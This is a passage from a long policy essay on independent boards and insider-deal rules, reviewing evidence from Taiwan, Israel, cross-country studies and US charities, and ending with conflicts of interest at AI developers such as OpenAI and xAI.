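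Taiwan's independent directors had trouble getting information about insider deals, which controlling shareholders had little reason to volunteer. They generally chose boards they already knew, to reduce the risk of joining a company they could not understand. As a result, many had close social relationships with the shareholders they were supposed to watch. Companies also had little incentive to consult them, because Taiwanese courts, unlike Delaware's, did not defer to an independent board's approval. Taiwan's older system of separate company supervisors further weakened the new directors' position. Lin's evidence does not measure how much money minority shareholders lost.

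For controlled companies, the research as a whole best supports requiring independent directors where shareholders have weak legal protection. Oddly, the American rules exempt controlled companies from most of the requirements and apply them in full to companies where the measured benefits are doubtful. But Dahya and colleagues' results for countries with strong legal protection give little reason to expect a large gain from ending the exemption, though only 16 of their companies were American. Taiwan's experience suggests that any mandate for controlled companies should also require them to submit insider deals to the independent directors, so that the directors can reject them.

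## Whether transaction rules work without independent boards

Taiwan's independent directors rarely saw an insider deal unless the law required companies to submit it to them, so rules on particular deals can determine how much a board can do. It is harder to tell whether those rules also work where the board is weak. Researchers have studied this by comparing the laws of many countries and, more usefully, by tracking companies before and after a single rule changed.

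### One deal in 72 countries

Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2008), in *The law and economics of self-dealing*, asked law firms around the world how their country's law would treat the same invented deal. Mr James owns 60% of Buyer, a listed food manufacturer, and 90% of Seller, a chain of hardware shops that has closed many branches and has idle lorries. He sits on Buyer's five-member board with two directors he chose, and his son is Buyer's chief executive. He proposes that Buyer purchase the lorries for cash equal to 10% of its assets. If Buyer overpays by $300,000, Mr James loses $180,000 on his Buyer shares but gains $270,000 on his Seller shares, leaving him $90,000 better off.

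The lawyers had to assume that Mr James made every disclosure and obtained every approval the law required, that he voted for the deal wherever the law let him, and that the other shareholders then sued. The study therefore measures how hard it is for an insider to profit while following the rules, and does not cover frauds like Enron's. Firms in 102 countries filled in the questionnaire. Djankov and colleagues used the 72 countries whose firms confirmed the final coding, which reflected the law in May 2003.

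Each country's score runs from 0 to 1 and has four equal parts.

| What the law requires or allows | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| Shareholders with no stake must approve the deal | 25% |
| Before approval: disclosure by Buyer, disclosure by Mr James, and review by an independent expert | 25% |
| Disclosure in annual reports and similar filings | 25% |
| In court: the right to sue, the power to undo the deal, the liability of Mr James, the liability of those who approved it, and access to evidence | 25% |

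Countries get no credit in the score for requiring approval by disinterested directors. This makes the score useful here, because it measures the rules on a deal largely independently of the make-up of the board. Italy required such approval but ranked only 35th, partly because directors there were hard to sue, while Britain ranked third.

Countries with higher scores had larger stock markets and more listed companies for their population. They also had lower control premiums, the extra price a buyer pays for a controlling block of shares. The premium roughly indicates how much a controlling shareholder expects to take from the company. It averaged 11% in the 39 countries with data. In countries that required a vote of disinterested shareholders, it was about 8 percentage points lower than elsewhere, after adjustment for national income and the speed of the courts. Neither fines nor prison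 terms predicted larger stock markets.

These are only correlations. A country with a large stock market has more investors to lobby for protection, so large markets may lead to strict rules as well as result from them. Countries with strict rules on insider deals also tend to have other laws that investors like. When Djankov and colleagues controlled for what companies must disclose when they first sell shares to the public, the self-dealing score no longer had a statistically significant relationship with any of their outcomes. They also tried to isolate the effect of the rules by using the origin of each country's legal system, which long predates its modern stock market, but they concede that legal origin affects many other laws that matter to investors. Their main comparisons also do not adjust for how independent each country's boards were.

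### Israel's veto over insiders' pay

A change to one rule in Israel provides a better test. Almost every listed company there has a controlling shareholder, and many of these shareholders hold paid jobs in the company or have relatives who do. Before 2011, such pay needed the support of only a third of the minority shareholders, and one approval lasted as long as the arrangement did. A reform in 2011 raised the requirement to a majority and made companies hold a new vote every three years.

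*The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling* (Fried, Kamar and Yafeh, 2019) followed about 4,900 executives at 554 companies from 2008 to 2015. It compared controlling shareholders and their relatives with executives who had no connection to them and whose pay the new veto did not cover. After the reform, controlling shareholders and their relatives earned 13% to 17% less than if their pay had moved in line with that of the other executives. Both groups worked under the same boards, so it is unlikely that the difference arose because directors became stricter about pay in general.

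Minority shareholders used their power over pay. Of the 773 pay packages they approved after the reform, 280 (36%) included a pay cut, about twice the rate for other kinds of approval. Rami Levy, who controlled and ran a supermarket chain, halved his bonus to win the vote, and his total pay fell by 26%. Other insiders gave up their jobs or their salaries. The share of insiders who dropped off their company's published list of its best-paid people each year rose from about 6% before the reform to between 9% and 12% afterwards. About 50 of those who dropped off stayed in their posts for little or no pay.

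The three-year deadline mattered because, without it, an insider who expected to lose a vote could have kept the old contract and never asked for a new one.

The reform required the same vote for deals outside the ordinary course of business. Insiders might otherwise have made up the lost pay through contracts between the company and their own businesses. At 108 large companies, the value of insider deals other than pay roughly halved relative to assets. Fried and colleagues are cautious about this figure because it does not show whether the remaining deals were fair. They also found no significant rise in the market value of companies that cut insiders' pay. This suggests that outside shareholders can make insiders take less, even if the amounts are too small to change the company's value.

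There is less evidence from other countries. Fried and colleagues cite Li's study of India, which found that investors reacted well to a new minority shareholder vote at companies with many insider deals, and that those deals became more closely associated with profits. They also cite research on a Chinese reform that gave minority shareholders a vote on new share issues, but it had no unaffected share issues for comparison.

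### Timing and disclosure

Shareholders cannot vote on every small purchase, so it helps to know which deals are most likely to be harmful. In *Not All Related Party Transactions (RPTs) Are the Same*, Ryngaert and Thomas (2012) separated deals made before the other party became an insider from deals made afterwards. If a company invites the supplier's owner onto its board a year after signing the $1.2 million contract, the owner had no seat on the board when the two sides agreed the price.

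Ryngaert and Thomas found that these earlier deals were harmless at worst, and that companies with more of them had higher market values relative to their assets. Companies with more of the later deals were less profitable and more likely to get into financial trouble, and their share prices fell when they first disclosed the deals. When Ryngaert and Thomas counted both kinds together, they generally found no relationship with performance.

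Some of the financial trouble may have come first, since a struggling company may turn to its insiders because nobody else will deal with it. Investors might also read such a deal as a sign of distress, which would explain part of the fall in share prices. Still, the difference is large enough to guide rules. A legislature could reasonably demand less scrutiny of contracts that predate the relationship, if renewals count as new deals. Otherwise a supplier's owner could join the board and raise the price at the first renewal.

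Disclosure is the cheapest of these rules. Since 2006, the SEC has required companies to describe how they review insider deals. *Economic consequences of corporate governance disclosure* (2020), by Ole-Kristian Hope and Haihao Lu, compares companies that began to describe their procedures because of the rule with the few that had already done so voluntarily. It uses hand-collected data for 2004, 2007 and 2010 from the S&P 1500, an index of American companies of all sizes, according to their summary of the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Insider deals became less common at the companies that had to start disclosing, relative to the others, and investors accepted a lower return for holding their shares.

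The effects were stronger at companies whose boards were less independent or had weaker reasons to monitor managers. This is the most direct evidence that a rule on deals can make up for a weak board. But by 2007 the exchanges already required an independent majority at most of these companies, so the weak boards in the study were weak only compared with the others. The result may not hold for a board on which everyone works for the chief executive. The SEC also changed its executive pay rules in the same document, and some of the deals that disappeared may have been good ones.

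The SEC's proposal of May 2026 would probably exempt mid-sized companies from this disclosure requirement. Hope and Lu's results are a reason to keep it, at least for those with weak boards. Even with disclosure, investors learn that a deal took place but not why or in whose interest, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *CEO Narcissism, Related-Party Transactions, and the Limits of Disclosure* points out.

### Courts, journalists and business norms

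Enriques argues that no rule on insider deals can prevent extraction without experienced courts or committed regulators to enforce it. He thinks such a rule also needs an independent financial press and a business culture that disapproves of looting.

Enriques argues that even a flat ban on contracts with insiders depends on good courts, although judges would not have to decide whether a price was fair. The chief executive can evade the ban by putting the supplier in a friend's name, and a court must then work out who really controls the supplier. A court that is good at this could probably police unfair deals without a ban. A weak court would miss the friend and leave the ban with little effect. Honest businesses will also sometimes break the ban to make a deal that benefits everyone, and one side may later use the ban to escape its obligations. Judges will then be tempted to invent exceptions,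 until the ban works much like a test of fairness.

Bad government can also give insiders a reason to evade the rules. Where officials seize company assets and tax collectors are corrupt, even a founder who owns the whole company has reason to keep as little wealth in it as possible, and contracts with the founder's other businesses are a convenient way to move money out. If the founder later sells shares to the public, the new shareholders inherit those contracts, which may be expensive to unwind.

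Djankov and colleagues give the press a similar role. They suspect that disclosure and shareholder votes work because journalists criticise bad deals and large investors organise against them, more than because small shareholders are sophisticated. Israel's experience is consistent with this, since newspapers there reported which executives were having trouble winning approval.

Rules may still do some good in less favourable conditions. Pop and Pop studied disclosure rules that Romania introduced in 2004 for companies on the Bucharest Stock Exchange. Those companies' shares gained 6% to 12% relative to similar companies on another Romanian market that the rules did not cover. The deals themselves may have changed less than the share prices did. But even Enriques accepts that a ban might reduce extraction in countries whose enforcement is neither very good nor very bad. His argument is strongest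 as a warning against expecting a rule to work equally well everywhere.

Some rules are also harder for courts to apply than others. A judge applying a fairness test has to work out what a contract was worth, while a judge enforcing a shareholder vote mainly has to check that the shareholders had the facts and that the insider's votes did not count. A vote therefore suits a country with mediocre courts better, if it has investors willing to vote against a controlling shareholder.

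### What Britain and Delaware gave up

Britain used to rely on a shareholder vote that excluded the insider. Enriques describes the rules for companies with a premium listing in London, then the stricter of its listing categories. These companies had to put any large insider deal outside the ordinary course of business to such a vote. Beforehand, they had to send shareholders full details, and the board had to state, on professional advice, that the terms were fair and reasonable.

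In July 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British listings, abolished this compulsory vote to help attract more companies to London. The board must still approve a large insider deal without its conflicted members, take advice on whether the terms are fair, and announce the deal to the market.

British company law separately requires a shareholder vote when a company buys a substantial asset from one of its directors, so Mr James would still have to put the lorries to a vote. But it was the listing rules that stopped him from voting, so he could now apparently approve the purchase with his own 60%.

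In 2003, according to Djankov and colleagues, British shareholders had little chance of winning a lawsuit over a deal that the other shareholders had properly approved, so the vote was their main protection. Delaware did not require a vote, and Mr James could even have taken part in the board's decision, but Buyer's board would then have had the difficult task of proving to a judge that the deal was entirely fair. Britain has since dropped the required vote without making lawsuits easier, and SB 21 made lawsuits harder in Delaware without requiring a vote. Both places now rely more on directors who have no stake in the deal.

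It is too early to tell whether insiders are getting better terms as a result. The Israeli results and the lower control premiums in countries with a compulsory vote are reasons to expect some will. Defenders of the British change can answer that Britain has kept much of its disclosure, and that in the 72-country study disclosure was at least as closely related to stock market size as voting was. Large investors can also try to remove directors who approve a bad deal, unless the insider has most of the votes.

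### Rules that can stand alone

Israel's veto comes closest to a rule that works whoever is on the board. The shareholders who voted had money at stake and did not owe their position to the insider. The insider could not avoid the vote by keeping an old contract, and no judge had to decide how much a chief executive was worth. A similar vote on the $1.2 million contract could protect shareholders even if all nine directors worked for the supplier's owner, as long as somebody could catch an owner who hid the connection or lied about the terms.

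A rule that relies on directors to approve a deal cannot work on its own, because its value depends on who those directors are. SB 21 and the new British rules are both of this kind, so their supporters cannot easily argue that board independence does not matter, at least in a company with a controlling shareholder.

Even a well-enforced voting requirement does not protect against deals that do not trigger it. Enriques gives several examples in which the company never deals with the insider. A controlling shareholder might have the company sell goods too cheaply to an unrelated buyer, who pays the shareholder a kickback. Or, if competition authorities order a parent company to sell part of its business, the parent could make its subsidiary sell a factory instead. The parent could choose a weak buyer that will not threaten it, even though a stronger competitor would have paid more.

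Insiders can also choose whichever form of deal the law restricts least. A controlling shareholder who wants to squeeze out minority shareholders can merge the company into another business or offer to buy their shares directly. Delaware's courts used to examine the direct offer less strictly than the merger, until they recognised that the two were equivalent.

Lawmakers can widen the trigger. Britain's listing rules also cover some deals with outsiders whose purpose and effect is to benefit an insider, which may catch the kickback. But a wider trigger also covers more innocent deals. Requiring a special vote on every new share issue because a few are used to cheat somebody would make raising money slower and more expensive. Enriques thinks a court should deal with such unusual cases afterwards, which again requires a court that can recognise them.

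An independent director could object to the sale of the factory even if no rule applied to it. But in a subsidiary, the parent company that chose the weak buyer usually also appoints the directors.

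## Whether charities need a different answer from companies

Israel's veto worked because outside shareholders could refuse to approve an insider's pay. Most charities have nobody who can cast that vote. Some reformers would therefore regulate charity boards more tightly than company boards.

### Nobody to sell, vote or sue

A shareholder who distrusts the board can sell the shares, vote against the directors or go to court. Mead and Pollack looked for similar powers among the people involved with charities and concluded that most, including donors and paying customers, are in a reasonably similar position to their counterparts in companies. A donor, for instance, can stop giving. The exception is the beneficiaries, who receive a service without paying its full cost. A family that relies on a food bank may have nowhere else to go and no say in who runs it, yet it may suffer most if the directors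 fail.

The state attorney general is supposed to protect such people. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Address Nonprofit Governance Failures* (2020) argues that several public and private bodies could monitor charities, but that in practice their monitoring is little more than a formality. Peppiatt's *Searching for Optimal Governance on the Nonprofit Board* explains that attorneys general rarely sue directors for carelessness because they have more urgent cases, they are reluctant to second-guess volunteers, and the business judgement rule makes such cases hard to win. They do take up some large, prominent matters, such as OpenAI's restructuring, but they are unlikely to look into a food bank's supply contract.

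In a statement to the Senate Finance Committee, the law professor Evelyn Brody pointed out that many charities operate across state borders, so states that do little to enforce the law can rely on the few that do.

A charity's board approves the insider's deal, and its members are among the few people who can challenge the deal in court. If the chief executive's employees hold all nine seats, the charity loses both protections. This is the best argument for requiring some independent directors in charities even if companies can manage without them.

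A charity's independent directors, like its insiders, have no owners to answer to. Dent (2014), in *Corporate Governance Without Shareholders*, uses nonprofit boards as evidence that organisations do not run efficiently when boards face no strong shareholders. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2026), in *Control Without Ownership*, describe nonprofit governance as relatively weak because decision-makers at nonprofits have less at stake in meeting the organisation's goals than decision-makers at for-profit firms. If the problem is that nobody holds directors to account, replacing insiders with outsiders will only partly solve it.

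In 2013 the authorities arrested William Rapfogel, who ran the Metropolitan Council on Jewish Poverty in New York, for stealing more than $5 million from it through kickbacks. A watchful board might catch kickbacks that a rule on insider deals would miss. But a leading figure in Jewish philanthropy, whom Peppiatt quotes, thought the directors meant well and lacked the means to supervise effectively. Making more of them independent would not by itself have given them those means.

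### Volunteers are hard to find

Most charity directors are volunteers. Only 2% of the charities in Ostrower's survey paid directors for serving, while 70% said it was difficult to find directors and 20% said very difficult. An independence mandate would make the search harder by barring staff and relatives from some seats.

Small charities would probably feel this most. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Insider Deals and Other Controversial Board Practices Persist, Study Finds*, 26% of charities spending under $100,000 a year had board members who were related to one another, as did 19% of those spending between $100,000 and $500,000. These two groups make up about two-thirds of the charities the survey represents.

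A shortage of candidates may also lead to worse boards. Charities that had more trouble recruiting reported less active boards in every role Ostrower asked about, from financial oversight to fundraising. Weak boards may instead cause the recruiting trouble, since people are put off joining a board that is dull or badly run. But a charity that has to fill a seat by a legal deadline is more likely to accept someone who will do little.

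Peppiatt thinks reformers overlook how little time directors have. Checking the accounts leaves them less time for raising money or giving professional advice, which may do more for the charity. The best amount of oversight is therefore less than the most a board could provide. Michael Klausner and Jonathan Small proposed dividing a charity's board in two, so that some members govern and the rest help in other ways. A rich donor could then support the charity without having to supervise it. Peppiatt doubts that this would solve the problem, because the members who govern would still be short of time.

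Founders also object that outsiders will care less about the mission. Ostrower's results partly support them. Boards tended to be more active at charities that looked for directors who knew the field or had already volunteered at the charity. But where charities emphasised friendship with existing directors, boards were less active in every role except fundraising, where it made no difference. Founders therefore have a better case for appointing committed volunteers than friends. An unpaid volunteer with no family or business ties to the charity would usually pass a test of independence anyway.

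### Three concerns that change in a charity

Brakman Reiser (2007), in *Director Independence in the Independent Sector*, identifies three concerns behind rules on independent directors: directors may have a financial interest, lack objectivity, or be dominated by someone else. Brakman Reiser argues that all three take a different form in nonprofits, so lawmakers cannot simply copy the definition of independence they use for companies.

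Financial interest is the easiest kind of interest to define. Company directors usually receive fees and often shares, whereas charity directors seldom receive either. Their financial ties are more likely to come from a job at the charity or a business that sells to it. Directors may also give the charity money. Suppose a director donates $500,000 a year and wants the charity to hire a friend's firm. The director passes any test based on payments from the charity, but the other directors may be afraid to refuse.

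*Non Profit Organizations Should Prioritize Governance in Board Selection Decisions* (2022) criticises charities that accept money in exchange for influence. It proposes that charities disclose which directors donate and certify that good governance is their first priority when choosing a board. Disclosure would show outsiders which directors the rest of the board may be reluctant to offend. The certificate would achieve less, because any charity could sign one and it would be hard to disprove.

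Objectivity is harder to judge in a charity because directors have no common measure of success. A company's board can ask whether a proposal will raise profits, but a charity's board has to ask whether it will advance the mission, and directors who admire the founder may accept the founder's answer. A legal test can exclude the founder's brother but not people devoted to the founder's ideas, and a charity might struggle to find volunteers if it excluded them.

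Domination also has a different source in charities. The founder of a charity without members may have only one vote but have chosen all the other directors. Bebchuk and Hamdani propose giving outside shareholders a say over some of a company's board seats, but a charity has no outside shareholders. The closest equivalent is a charity whose members elect at least one director. In Ostrower's survey, the boards of these charities were more active in several roles, including financial oversight, planning and monitoring programmes. This fits the idea that it matters who appoints directors, though members may also be more likely to elect directors at charities that are already active.

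Whether the chief executive has a vote on the board may matter too. Ostrower found that boards were less active in financial oversight and in setting policy when the chief executive could vote, even after adjusting for size and other differences. Charities with such boards were also less likely to have an outside audit or a written conflict-of-interest policy. A rule barring the chief executive from voting would affect only one seat, so it would burden a small charity much less than a rule requiring an independent majority.

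### The IRS and boards without independent directors

The American dispute over charity boards has been about who may regulate them as well as how. State law governs how charities run themselves, but the IRS decides whether they qualify for tax exemption. *Federal Regulation of Nonprofit Board Independence* (Leff, 2011) describes a series of cases in which the IRS denied exemption to charities that lacked independent boards. Critics said that the IRS was imposing a board requirement and had exceeded its authority, but the IRS replied that it was imposing no such requirement.

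The denials can be reconciled with the IRS's reply if officials treat a one-family board as a sign that the family will benefit from the charity, but accept that other evidence could remove the suspicion. An applicant who must add outsiders or lose the exemption may still see little difference between that approach and a mandate. The approach is also less predictable than California's 49% limit, under which a charity at least knows what it must do.

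Leff proposes a middle way based on "independent stakeholders", which he uses both to justify the limited steps the IRS had taken and to set bounds on further intervention. One way to apply it would be to ask whether anyone outside the founding family has a stake in the charity and a reason to object if the family misuses its money. A family-run clinic with many outside donors and patients might then need less scrutiny of its board than a charity that one family funds, runs and controls. The advantage over a fixed quota is that this test concentrates on organisations that no outsider is watching. But patients may count as stakeholders without having any power, as Mead and Pollack's analysis of beneficiaries suggests.

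Formally, the IRS now relies on disclosure. Form 990, the annual return that many exempt organisations file, asks how many voting directors are independent. The law firm Reinhart's *Tax-Exempt Organizations and the Independent Governing Board* explains that an independent board is not a strict legal requirement for exemption, but that lacking one may attract unwelcome attention from the IRS and donors. It is less certain how much weight officials give to board independence when they consider a new applicant.

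The form's definition is stricter in one respect than California's. It excludes directors whom the charity pays as officers or employees, and those who receive more than $10,000 from it as contractors. It also excludes directors who took part, or whose family members took part, in an insider deal that the charity must report on the form's Schedule L. A director whose firm has a reportable contract with the charity is therefore not independent, even though the charity pays the firm and not the director. But a charity could report having no independent directors without breaking any rule about who may sit on its board.

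### How charities approve purchases from directors

In Ostrower's survey, more than 41% of charities spending over $10 million a year bought or rented from their directors, about twice the share among charities overall.

Of the charities that had made such deals, 82% said other directors had reviewed and approved them beforehand. Large and small charities had opposite weaknesses.

| Charities that bought or rented from directors | Spending under $100,000 a year | Spending over $40 million a year |
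|---|---|---|
| Other directors approved the deals beforehand | 90% | 66% |
| Had a written conflict-of-interest policy | 30% | 97% |
| Required directors to disclose their financial interests | 18% | 96% |

Nearly all the largest charities had a policy, but in about a third of them the board had not approved deals with insiders in advance. Perhaps staff handled the purchases and nobody thought to involve the board. The smallest charities usually asked the other directors for approval, but few had written guidance on what those directors should check. Chief executives supplied the answers, so the true approval rates may be lower.

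Rules on particular transactions could address both weaknesses without requiring new directors. A large charity needs a rule that its staff cannot sign the $1.2 million contract until the board approves it, while a small one needs a short form on which directors list their business interests. However, the survey did not compare the prices that independent and insider-dominated boards obtained, so it cannot show which boards were better at refusing bad deals.

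### State laws that help to detect misconduct

Desai and Yetman (2006), in *Constraining Managers without Owners*, studied whether state laws change how charities behave. They counted how many laws each state had from two lists: eleven that help officials detect misconduct, such as requirements for annual registration and audits, and six that help officials prosecute it. Tennessee had all eleven detection laws and Hawaii had none. The main sample covered 9,324 public charities between 1987 and 2000, excluding churches, schools and hospitals.

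Insiders do not report how much they take, so Desai and Yetman looked at indirect signs: officers' pay, the share of spending that went to charitable work, and whether a charity spent at least as much on fundraising as it received in donations. Charities in states with more detection laws did better on all three. Two more such laws, the difference between a state with fairly few and one with fairly many, were associated with an increase of just over half a percent in the share spent on charitable work and about 37% lower odds of very wasteful fundraising.

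In Desai and Yetman's 2006 draft, prosecution laws had no separate effect on public charities once the analysis included detection laws. That makes sense if charities mainly fear bad publicity, which can drive away donors even when a court later clears the charity. But the draft may overstate the difference between the two kinds of law, because Desai and Yetman credit stronger laws of both kinds in the abstract of the version published in 2015.

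States with many detection laws may also have more demanding donors or more active newspapers, which could explain some of the results. The study treated each state's laws as fixed throughout the period, so it could not compare charities before and after a law changed.

A charity manager can enrich himself by selling the charity's property and taking the proceeds as salary. Desai and Yetman found that officers' pay tended to be higher at charities that sold more property, but that the link was weaker in states where charities had to notify the attorney general of major sales. As a check, they repeated the test with a law unrelated to such sales and found that it made no difference to the link. This is the closest the research comes to testing a transaction-level rule for charities. The rule did not require an official to approve the sale, so knowing that one would hear of it may have been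 enough to restrain some managers.

The study shows that the law can influence charities without changing their boards. It does not show that detection laws work better than an independence mandate, because none of the seventeen laws governed who could sit on a board.

### Board independence and stolen assets

Since 2008 the IRS has required charities to report theft or other unauthorised use of their assets ("asset diversions") if the amount exceeds $250,000, or 5% of the charity's annual receipts or total assets. Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2015), in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations*, used these reports to compare boards and other safeguards. They matched 764 cases from 2008 to 2012 with 764 in which a charity of similar size, in the same field and year, had reported no diversion.

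On average, 81% of directors were independent at the charities that reported diversions, compared with 84% at the others. This difference was no longer statistically significant once Harris and colleagues accounted for other safeguards, even on a lenient test that counted only effects in the expected direction. Charities with diversions were also less likely to have a written conflict-of-interest policy (66% against 76% before adjustment), and that difference remained significant after adjustment.

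Some of the strongest results concerned outside monitoring. Harris and colleagues estimate that diversions were about 35% less likely at charities with an outside audit, and 38% less likely at those with government grants or debts to bond investors. Lenders and government agencies have their own money to protect and can insist on seeing the accounts, so they do part of the job that shareholders do in a company.

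These results are weaker evidence against independence mandates than they first appear. At least half the charities in each group reported that every director was independent, and about three-quarters had boards that were at least 85% independent, so much of the comparison depends on the remaining quarter. The study also covers theft by bookkeepers, volunteers and outsiders, which an independent director may have little chance of noticing. If a board openly approved the $1.2 million contract, the charity might not report it as a diversion, because the board had authorised the payment.

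The result for conflict policies is also limited, because careful charities may be more likely both to write a policy and to keep tight control of their money. The policy itself may not have prevented anything. Harris and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation, and they do not recommend that every charity adopt every safeguard.

### A small board rule and a strong deal rule

The evidence on charities modestly favours transaction-level rules and outside monitoring over a strict independence mandate. Studies have found some link between better conduct and conflict policies, audits and notice to attorneys general, but little link between conduct and the share of independent directors after accounting for other safeguards. None of these studies tested the California or New Hampshire board rules, or examined boards made up entirely of the chief executive's employees.

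Charities' lack of owners still justifies a minimum requirement for their boards. In another article, Brakman Reiser argues that the law should require group governance, so that one person cannot run a charity alone. Lawmakers could also require at least two directors to have no job, contract or family tie with the charity or its managers. A village charity could probably find two such people more easily than five, and either of them could object to the $1.2 million contract or, in most states, challenge it in court.

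Two friends of the founder could meet that requirement and approve anything, so the contract would still need an outside check. California already lets its attorney general approve insider deals, but having to approve every small purchase would overwhelm officials. Requiring charities to give advance notice of large insider deals, with the price and competing quotes attached, would make better use of officials' time. An official who saw a $900,000 quote beside the $1.2 million contract could ask why the charity was paying more without knowing anything about the directors' friendships.

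## Insider deals and safety conflicts at AI developers

AI developers need enormous amounts of electricity, computing equipment and data, and some of the people who run them have invested in businesses that sell these things. Deals between a developer and those businesses are ordinary self-dealing, like a company's purchases from a supplier its chief executive owns, and the rules for companies and charities apply to them. Safety conflicts, such as the temptation to release a model too early, are harder to fit under those rules.

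### Sam Altman's outside investments

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has no direct stake in the company and earned a salary of $66,000 in 2024. His wealth is in other businesses, including hundreds of startups, according to an April 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Mint. He has more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI, according to GeekWire's report on disclosures in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman would bear no direct share of OpenAI's loss on a bad deal, which makes his position more awkward than that of a director who owns part of the company.

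The biggest known conflict concerns Helion, a startup trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman testified that he owned about a third of it, a stake worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025. Helion had missed a target for its technology and was running short of cash when Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times the valuation announced in January 2025. OpenAI refused to invest but obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035. Helion has mentioned that contract to investors while raising money.

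In 2025 Altman suggested that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket company in which his family office had invested. People close to OpenAI told the Journal in December that the talks were no longer active, though discussions about a launch agreement continued into 2026. Altman also helped negotiate a $200 million data deal with the social media company Reddit while he owned a large stake in it. He testified that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about the dispute behind the deal. That may have been sensible, but an insider's knowledge is the usual argument for letting them take part in a deal despite a conflict of interest.

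The OpenAI Startup Fund invested in young AI companies under OpenAI's name, but Altman was its legal owner until 2024. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him in 2023, later said that he had not told the board that he owned it. OpenAI replied that the arrangement was temporary and that Altman had no financial interest in the fund. If so, he took no money from OpenAI, but the directors still needed to know who controlled a fund that used its name.

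### Helion under a transaction-level rule

The proposed investment would trigger almost any rule on insider deals, since the chief executive owned a third of the company receiving the money. Some related favours would not trigger these rules. While SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to invest in Helion too, and it did. OpenAI was not a party to that deal, but Altman's job there may have given SoftBank a reason to please him.

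OpenAI's internal disclosure seems to have improved. Some of the directors who dismissed Altman felt they knew too little about his investments to judge how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. The new board created an audit committee to review conflicts of interest and strengthened its policy on them. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, testified in May 2026 that Altman had been "proactive and transparent", according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. But OpenAI has never published the details of the policy, so outsiders cannot tell what Altman must report or when he must stand aside.

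Altman said he recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. Asked what this meant, he said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". On that description, he could still suggest the deal, which he did, and argue for it. The employees who assessed it worked for him, and some avoided an internal chat channel about the investment because they feared their comments might end up in court. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, could not easily take Altman's place, because he has a share in Altman's family fund and stakes in two startups that Altman backed, as the House Oversight Committee (2026) noted in a letter to Altman. New Hampshire's rule for charities is stricter than the recusal Altman described, because it requires the interested director to leave the room except to answer questions.

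A fairness test would have been hard to apply because Helion does not publish its research and no company has yet shown that fusion can produce power commercially. The best available benchmark is Helion's later decision to cut its fundraising target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion. OpenAI's $500 million would have bought about 1.4% of the company at a valuation of $35 billion. The same stake costs about $214 million at $15 billion, so by that measure OpenAI would have overpaid by about $286 million. This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI's refusal may have lowered the price. The lower price was also not entirely at arm's length, since Thrive Capital, the investor expected to lead the round, is a large shareholder in OpenAI and a loyal backer of Altman.

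Altman also stood to gain more than the overpayment. A third of a company valued at $35 billion is worth nearly $12 billion on paper, about $10 billion more than his stake in late 2025. In the $1.2 million contract, the insider's firm gains exactly what the organisation loses, but here a modest investment at a high valuation could have raised the value of all Altman's existing shares. A court that looked only at whether OpenAI received $500 million worth of Helion would miss most of the benefit to him. The power contract raises the same problem, since it may increase Helion's valuation even if OpenAI never buys any electricity.

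The last part of the rule is the remedy. There was no investment to undo, and the other deals have so far led to inquiries but no ruling. In May 2026 the House committee asked OpenAI for a briefing and for all its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. Six Republican attorneys general asked the SEC to examine Altman's conflicts before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Politics may have played a part, since the committee's chairman, James Comer, had supported Musk's work in government, and Musk owns a competitor. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit that month because he filed it too late, so the trial did not decide whether these deals were proper.

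A stock market listing would force OpenAI to disclose more. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, the company confidentially filed a draft prospectus in May 2026, but Altman said in September that it would not list before 2027 so that it could concentrate on the safety of increasingly capable systems. The delay may be good for safety, but it also postpones public disclosure of Altman's dealings.

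On the evidence so far, rules on particular transactions can handle the Helion investment, and OpenAI's refusal suggests that some check worked. But Altman could propose the deal before standing aside, his employees had to assess it, and nobody outside the company can read the policy.

### Deals among Elon Musk's companies

Elon Musk's conflicts are easier to see because he runs several large companies that do business with one another. His AI developer, xAI, bought his social network X in March 2025 in a deal that valued X at $33 billion. SpaceX, his rocket company, committed $2 billion to xAI that July, according to TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026). In January 2026 Tesla revealed that it had also invested $2 billion in xAI. Tesla's shareholders had voted on the idea the year before, and votes against and abstentions together outnumbered votes in favour,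 MyJoyOnline reports. That vote did not decide the matter, unlike Israel's veto on insiders' pay.

SpaceX then bought xAI. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* is dated 31 January 2026 and set the closing for 2 February. Its opening clauses record that xAI's "sole director" approved the deal and that SpaceX's directors approved it unanimously. These clauses mention no special committee at either company. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Reuters figures in Outlook Business' *SpaceX Acquires xAI*.

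Because SpaceX paid mostly in its own shares, those two valuations determined who gained. On these figures, xAI's owners received a fifth of the combined company. If xAI was really worth only $150 billion, the combined company would be worth $1.15 trillion and a fifth of it $230 billion, so SpaceX's owners would have given xAI's owners $80 billion. Someone who owned the same percentage of both companies would neither gain nor lose, but an investor in SpaceX alone would lose money. The value of xAI was hard to check. It had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026).

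A lawyer for SpaceX at Gibson Dunn (2026) acknowledged that the deal had to "tackle related party transaction issues" but gave no details. SpaceX and xAI did not immediately reply when Fortune (2026) asked for comment. SpaceX is a Texas company, and xAI was a Nevada company. Nevada law is less helpful than Delaware's to shareholders who want to sue. They must make a plausible case that the insider knowingly did wrong, whereas in Delaware unfair dealing may be enough (The D&O Diary, *The SpaceX xAI Merger*, 2026).

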